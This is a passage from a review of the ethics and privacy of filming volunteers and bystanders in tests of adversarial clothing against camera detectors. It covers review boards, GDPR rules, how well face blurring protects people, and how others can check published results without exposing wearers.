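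Under the Common Rule, a test with colleagues may be exempt because disclosure would hardly harm them, but the same test with people who could lose their jobs or face prosecution would not meet that condition. Unless the researchers made the footage unidentifiable, the second test would need at least a limited review of how they protect it. Review boards must also check that researchers select participants fairly and that studies with people vulnerable to pressure include additional safeguards. Payment is one source of such pressure, since someone short of money may find even a small fee hard to refuse.

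Albert and colleagues acknowledge that researchers without experience of working with marginalised groups may harm those groups. They hope review boards will serve as a stopgap, and they intend to return to the problem in future work. This answer is weak because they also argue in the same paper that boards often lack the expertise and diversity to deal with discrimination, and that industry mostly has no such boards. A board can invite outside experts to advise it, which would help only if the study comes before a board.

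They also concede that better attacks could "work both ways", because someone could use the same techniques against the groups they were meant to protect. They still judge that giving individuals more control outweighs the state's security concerns. A participant may not share this political judgement, so the consent form should explain that people other than protesters may use the results.

Researchers could reduce the risk to wearers by leaving personal details that a camera can't see out of the test records. Skin tone, height and the use of a wheelchair may change how well an object works, so tests need wearers who vary in these respects. A wearer's occupation or immigration status does not change how a detector responds to a shirt, so researchers don't need to store it with images of the wearer's face. Sex workers and undocumented migrants can help with the design in an interview, without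 a camera in the room, by telling researchers where the cameras are and what they could wear without attracting attention.

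## Faces in test footage, bystanders and the limits of blurring

Someone who agrees to wear an adversarial shirt for an afternoon may not expect their face to stay online for years. Suppose a doctoral student wears one, and a frame with the student's face in plain view goes into a paper. That frame could expose the student in four steps:

1. News sites, blogs and lecture slides copy the frame.
2. A face search service finds a copy and stores a feature vector for the face. PimEyes has offered such searches to the public, and Clearview AI to police forces.
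3. Somebody uploads another photograph of the student, perhaps from a job application or a demonstration, and the service returns the frame.
4. The paper supplies the student's university and often the place of filming, and reveals that the student has helped to test clothing that evades cameras.

A reader can also start with the frame and search for the face, which may lead to a staff page with the person's name.

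All of this is possible with existing tools, but Albert and colleagues don't describe anyone who lost a job or attracted police attention because of a picture in one of these papers. The added risk also depends on who wears the object. The three authors who wore the 2016 glasses were already named on the paper's first page, whereas volunteers usually aren't named, so their faces may be the only way to identify them.

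### Which papers blur faces

Albert and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues blurred the faces of the people in their T-shirt test, but that most of the seven papers left faces visible. Albert and colleagues mention this in one sentence and do not argue in detail about the harm an unblurred picture could do. Xu and colleagues do not discuss the blurring in their text.

The tested object probably explains part of the difference. Blurring a face in a T-shirt paper hides almost nothing relevant to the test, but blurring a face with adversarial glasses hides the glasses too. Four of the seven papers tested eyewear or hats, which act on the face or just above it. Only the other three, which tested clothing or a cardboard patch, could have blurred whole faces without losing much.

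Albert and colleagues also write that ethics review boards tend to focus on privacy at the expense of fairness in research with large datasets. If so, a board would probably have asked about the faces even if it had overlooked the small samples.

### People who only walked past

Bystanders have not agreed to take part in a test. Xu and colleagues tested their shirt in a car park with pedestrians and at "a crossroad with busy traffic and crowd". Their caption for the frames from these places mentions only the person in the shirt, and they do not say whether anyone told the passers-by about the filming. Their description shows that other people were near the camera, but not whether any of them can be recognised in the published frames.

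Wu and colleagues' shopping-mall test raises the same question, because they don't mention permission from the shoppers or the mall in the main text. Liu and colleagues do report seeking consent for their 110 photographs. They could plausibly have asked everyone in a half-empty cafe, but it is hard to see how they could have done so in a packed station.

Researchers have a better reason to film strangers when they test crowd counting than when they test an adversarial shirt, because crowd counting needs a crowd. In their digital tests, Xu and colleagues counted a frame as a success only if the detector missed the person in the adversarial shirt and found the person in ordinary clothes, and volunteers can fill both roles.

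American research rules would probably not protect someone at the crossroads. The Common Rule covers observation of private behaviour, meaning behaviour in places where people can reasonably expect not to be watched or recorded, and a busy street is not such a place.

Researchers can easily make small faces in the background much harder to recognise by publishing only the reduced frames they run the detector on, which still lets others repeat the test. Xu and colleagues, for example, shrank their videos to 416 × 416 pixels before running the detectors. At that size, a face 100 pixels high in a frame of 1,920 pixels becomes only about 22 pixels high. Shrinking the frames does little to protect someone who walked close to the camera.

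### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to footage in which people are identifiable, even if they are not the subject of the study. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) explains that the GDPR lets researchers keep personal data for longer than others may, reuse it in new studies and sometimes refuse a request to delete it. These rules cover only genuine research, which the board judges by six factors, including a systematic method, ethical standards and verifiable results. A clothing brand that films shoppers for an advertisement would not qualify.

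Researchers do not always need a bystander's consent under the GDPR. They may be able to rely on a "legitimate interest", which they must weigh against the interests of the people filmed. The European Data Protection Board gives scientific research considerable weight in that balance. The rules are stricter for biometric data, which the GDPR defines as data produced by technical processing that allows or confirms a person's unique identification. A detector that draws boxes around pedestrians does not identify them, but researchers who test adversarial glasses by computing a vector for every face in the street may well be processing biometric data about everyone who passes. They would then generally need explicit consent or a specific law that permits the processing.

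People who film others must inform them even when they don't need their permission. CJEU's *GDPR* (2025), a press release from the EU's Court of Justice, summarises a case about Stockholm ticket inspectors who wore body cameras. The court ruled that the transport company had to give passengers certain information immediately. A warning sign could carry the most important points, and the rest could be provided somewhere easy to reach.

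The court's reasoning matters for street tests because the GDPR has one article for data collected from the person concerned and another for data obtained elsewhere. A&O Shearman's *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information*, a law firm's summary, explains that filming people counts as collecting data from them, even if they take no active part. The exemption for "disproportionate effort" is in the article on data obtained elsewhere, so a laboratory that downloads somebody else's street footage may be able to use it, but one that does its own filming apparently cannot. A sign telling passers-by about the filming would not spoil a test of an adversarial shirt, since the result does not depend on how they behave.

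Research funding does not protect a project that lacks a legal basis for processing data. According to Statewatch's *Italy*, the Italian privacy authority fined Trento city council €50,000 over two EU-funded projects that tested AI surveillance in the city. A third project was not penalised because it had not yet processed any data. According to the council's own document (Comune di Trento, 2025), the authority found no suitable legal basis for the processing. The projects recorded sound as well as video and aimed to detect crime, so they were more intrusive than a test of one shirt. Still, the fine is a documented penalty for research in public spaces, whereas harm from the pictures in adversarial clothing papers remains hypothetical.

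### Consent to publication

Agreeing to take part in a test is different from agreeing to appear in its publications. A wearer might accept a small picture in a paper but object to a promotional video or a public dataset. The EDPB describes "dynamic consent", in which researchers ask separately about different projects, or parts of them, as their purposes become known. In a clothing test, researchers could show wearers the chosen frames before submission and ask about each place where they will appear. The consent form should also warn that deleting the researchers' copy later will not remove copies held by others.

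Bystanders seldom get that choice, so researchers should remove their faces unless the result depends on them. The board says that researchers must anonymise personal data wherever they can achieve their purpose with anonymous data, and it lists anonymisation before publication as a possible safeguard. A passer-by who recognised themselves in a figure could ask for deletion. Researchers may refuse only if deletion would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it, which would be difficult to argue for a stranger's face in the background of a test of an adversarial shirt.

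The board also expects researchers to use state-of-the-art methods and keep checking that they work. In April, EDPB (2026) said it was still working on separate guidelines on anonymisation. For now, a laboratory has to judge from the technical evidence whether a blurred face is anonymous.

### What blurring removes

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Pixelation divides the face into square cells and gives each cell one average colour. Masking covers the face with a solid block, and face replacement swaps the face for a computer-generated one.

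Suppose a cell contains four pixels with brightness values of 40, 80, 120 and 160. Pixelation sets all four to their average, 100. Many other sets of four values have the same average, so software cannot recover the originals from that cell alone. But an attacker who thinks the person is either Ana or Ben can pixelate a photograph of each in the same way and compare the results. If the matching cell is 98 for Ana and 131 for Ben, that is only weak evidence for Ana, but comparing all the cells in the face may clearly identify her.

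*How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) argues that strong blurring destroys the detail needed to recover the original, and that software for sharpening small pictures only invents a plausible face. It also cites research in which software matched blurred and pixelated images to similarly distorted ones. A blurred face could therefore still be matched to the right person, even if a sharpened version could point to someone else.

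The strength of the blur matters a great deal. *Privacy Enhancement for Cloud-Based Few-Shot Learning* (2022) measured how often software could identify celebrities' faces, with these results:

| Picture | Faces identified |
|---|---|
| Original | 68.12% |
| Blurred, radius 2 | 7.34% |
| Blurred, radius 2, then cleaned up by a denoising program | 54.01% |
| Pixelated, cell size 2 | 53.73% |
| Pixelated, cell size 6 | 4.82% |

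The blur seemed to protect about nine people in ten, but the denoising program restored almost four fifths of the original accuracy. A researcher who ran only ordinary face recognition on the blurred pictures would have greatly overestimated the protection. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) describes earlier work in which software recognised 99% of faces despite obfuscation. It also describes a separate finding that simple blurring and pixelation with cells of 2 to 4 pixels do not prevent identification.

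According to the 2020 study, Google has blurred faces in Street View since 2009 without a major incident of deblurring. This is some reassurance about strong blurring, but the people in Street View could be almost anyone. The wearer in a paper is often one of its authors or a colleague, so an attacker may need to compare the blurred face with only twenty photographs on a laboratory's website. With so few candidates, the same blur may not be enough to hide who the wearer is.

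Covering a face with a solid block leaves no facial detail to compare. Face replacement also removes the original features, but some methods leave traces that software can use to reconstruct them. *HYDRO* (2026) adds weak noise to the replaced face to try to destroy these traces. A second network then removes the noise to make the picture look natural. This network needs an identity vector as a guide, so the program gives it the original person's vector multiplied by −1. For example, (3, 4) becomes (−3, −4), which points in the opposite direction and has a cosine similarity of −1 with the original.

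Replacing a face, unlike covering it with a black box, may produce one that resembles another real person. Wei, Yu and Zhao therefore require that a de-identified face match nobody. Otherwise, a face search could wrongly identify an uninvolved person as a tester of anti-surveillance clothing.

### Recognition without a face

Hiding the face leaves the body, the clothes and the surroundings. Oh, Benenson and colleagues (2016), in *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media*, tested how much these reveal in photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Their system combined features of the head, the body and the whole scene, and learned each person's appearance from about ten labelled photographs. It then tried to name the people in other photographs:

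| Person's head | Photographs from the same event | Photographs from different days |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 91.5% | 47.4% |
| Blacked out | 80.9% | 14.7% |
| Guessing the most common person every time | 1.04% | 4.65% |

In photographs from the same event, a black box over the head lowered accuracy by only about 11 percentage points. The system did much worse when people had changed their clothes and surroundings, but it was still about three times as accurate as guessing. These results come from an older type of network, and photographs from one event can be nearly identical, so neither column gives the risk for a particular paper.

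The same-event column is still the more relevant one for many clothing tests, because a wearer may appear in a dozen frames from one afternoon, always in the same trousers, shoes and distinctive shirt. If the laboratory posts one unblurred picture from that day on social media, viewers may be able to use it to identify the person in all the blurred ones. The team therefore has to apply blurring to every picture and video it releases. Changing the wearer's other clothes between filming and publicity photographs would also help.

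Clothing also helps software follow strangers from camera to camera. The 2020 study found that blurring faces had little effect on this tracking. Wei, Yu and Zhao note that body shape and gait can also identify people, and treat hiding the face as only one part of hiding a person.

Software can replace the whole body instead. *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) does this with an image generator, and a detector trained on the resulting pictures detected people just as well as one trained on the originals. This would suit bystanders, but not the wearer of an adversarial shirt, because replacing the body also replaces the shirt.

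### How obfuscation affects a detector

Anyone testing an adversarial shirt needs to know whether blurring a face changes the detector's result. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023), which presents a collection of driving footage, provides some evidence. It compares versions of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv7, trained on original pictures, on blurred ones and on ones with replaced faces. When tested on original pictures, the detectors showed no statistically significant drop in performance from either kind of anonymisation.

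*Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* (2023) also found no significant loss from face anonymisation on some datasets. But on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, blurring or masking faces cut accuracy in locating points on the body, such as joints, by more than 10%. This is probably because the network learned to treat the blur as a sign of a person. Faces are larger in many everyday photographs than in street scenes, so blurring them changes more of the picture.

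These experiments used altered pictures for training, whereas someone who checks a shirt result from published frames runs an existing detector on altered pictures. *DisguisOR* (2023), a study of footage from operating theatres, is closer to the second case. Blurring, pixelating or blackening faces made a face detector too inaccurate for most uses, while replacing them reduced its accuracy by only 2% in the easiest setting. Software that locates body joints was less affected, but changes to the head measurably worsened its detection of the hips. Blurring can therefore affect a network's output for parts of the body that are not blurred.

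Even a small effect of blurring on detection scores could change a shirt's measured success rate. At a detection threshold of 0.7, a blur that lowers the wearer's score from 0.72 to 0.68 would turn a detection into a miss, which would count as a success for the shirt. Researchers can avoid this by running the detector before they blur anything. They can then run it again on the blurred frames, including those with an ordinary shirt, and publish both sets of scores.

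Crowd photographs are harder to blur without affecting the result. Liu and colleagues observe that almost all density-map models rely on features of heads. Blurring every head in a picture of a station may therefore change the count, with or without an adversarial patch.

### Checking a result without exposing the wearer

Privacy and replication conflict much more in face recognition. Suppose a paper reports that adversarial glasses prevented recognition in 90 of 100 frames, but the published frames have blurred faces. If a model fails on all 100, readers can't conclude anything about the glasses, because it might also fail on blurred frames of the same person without them. Publishing the face vectors instead would let others check the similarity scores, but anyone with the same model could also use the vectors to identify the wearer by comparing them with photographs of possible wearers.

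Replacing the face does not help, since the pattern has to work on the wearer's own features. One compromise is to make the replacement reversible. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) describes a method that recovers the original face from the altered picture and a secret key. A laboratory could publish the altered frames and give the key only to approved researchers. However, the recovered face is an approximation, so a similarity score near the threshold could cross it. If the key leaked, anyone who had downloaded the frames could restore the faces.

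Controlled access to the originals avoids the approximation. The EDPB describes a secure system in which approved researchers work remotely and can download only aggregate results that contain no personal data. For a test of glasses, an outside team could run its own copy of the model on the original frames and download only the success rates. The board also accepts that a laboratory may keep identifiable originals so that others can reproduce or review its results, even if it shares only anonymous data. Remote access requires an institution to maintain the system and vet applicants for years, which is hard for a small team to do after its paper is published.

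Other arrangements avoid some of the problem before filming starts:

| Arrangement | Whose privacy is at risk | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access to originals | Wearers and any bystanders, if the files leak | The original result | Long-term cost |
| Actors who agree to publication | The actors | The original result, from public footage | People with most to lose may refuse |
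| A closed site | Only people who were invited | Depends on what they agree to release | Less varied than a street |
| Cardboard cut-outs | Nobody in the test | The effect on a stiff, motionless figure | No moving body or cloth |
| Synthetic people | Nobody, if the faces match no real person | The digital result | No physical wearer |

Actors and a closed site work well together. A team could hire twenty people to cross a private car park, one of them in the adversarial shirt, and publish everything with their agreement. The test would be less realistic, because Xu and colleagues' shirt did worse at the crossroads than in an office, and a test in a quiet car park might miss such a difference. The team could also film a few sequences in a real street, with a sign about the filming, and publish only the scores and blurred frames from that footage.

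Using actors works less well when a test needs people whom surveillance puts at risk. People willing to have their faces permanently public may be those with the least to fear, so requiring all footage to be public would exclude some of the people Albert and colleagues want to include. Controlled access to the footage suits these participants better.

Testing with cut-outs and synthetic people protects everyone's privacy, but the results apply more narrowly. Synthetic faces could still replace real ones in some laboratory tests, such as the one in which Fitzsimmons and Czajka filmed photographs on a laptop screen.

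Outsiders can also repeat an experiment without seeing the original faces. If a team publishes its pattern, code, printing instructions and the scores for each frame, another laboratory can print the object and film its own volunteers. For a shirt or mask meant to work on anyone, this is more informative than rerunning a model on the old footage, because it adds new wearers to a very small sample. For glasses or hat stickers made for one person, the second laboratory has to compute new patterns for its own volunteers. This tests whether the method works on other people, but checking whether the first team calculated its result correctly requires the original images.
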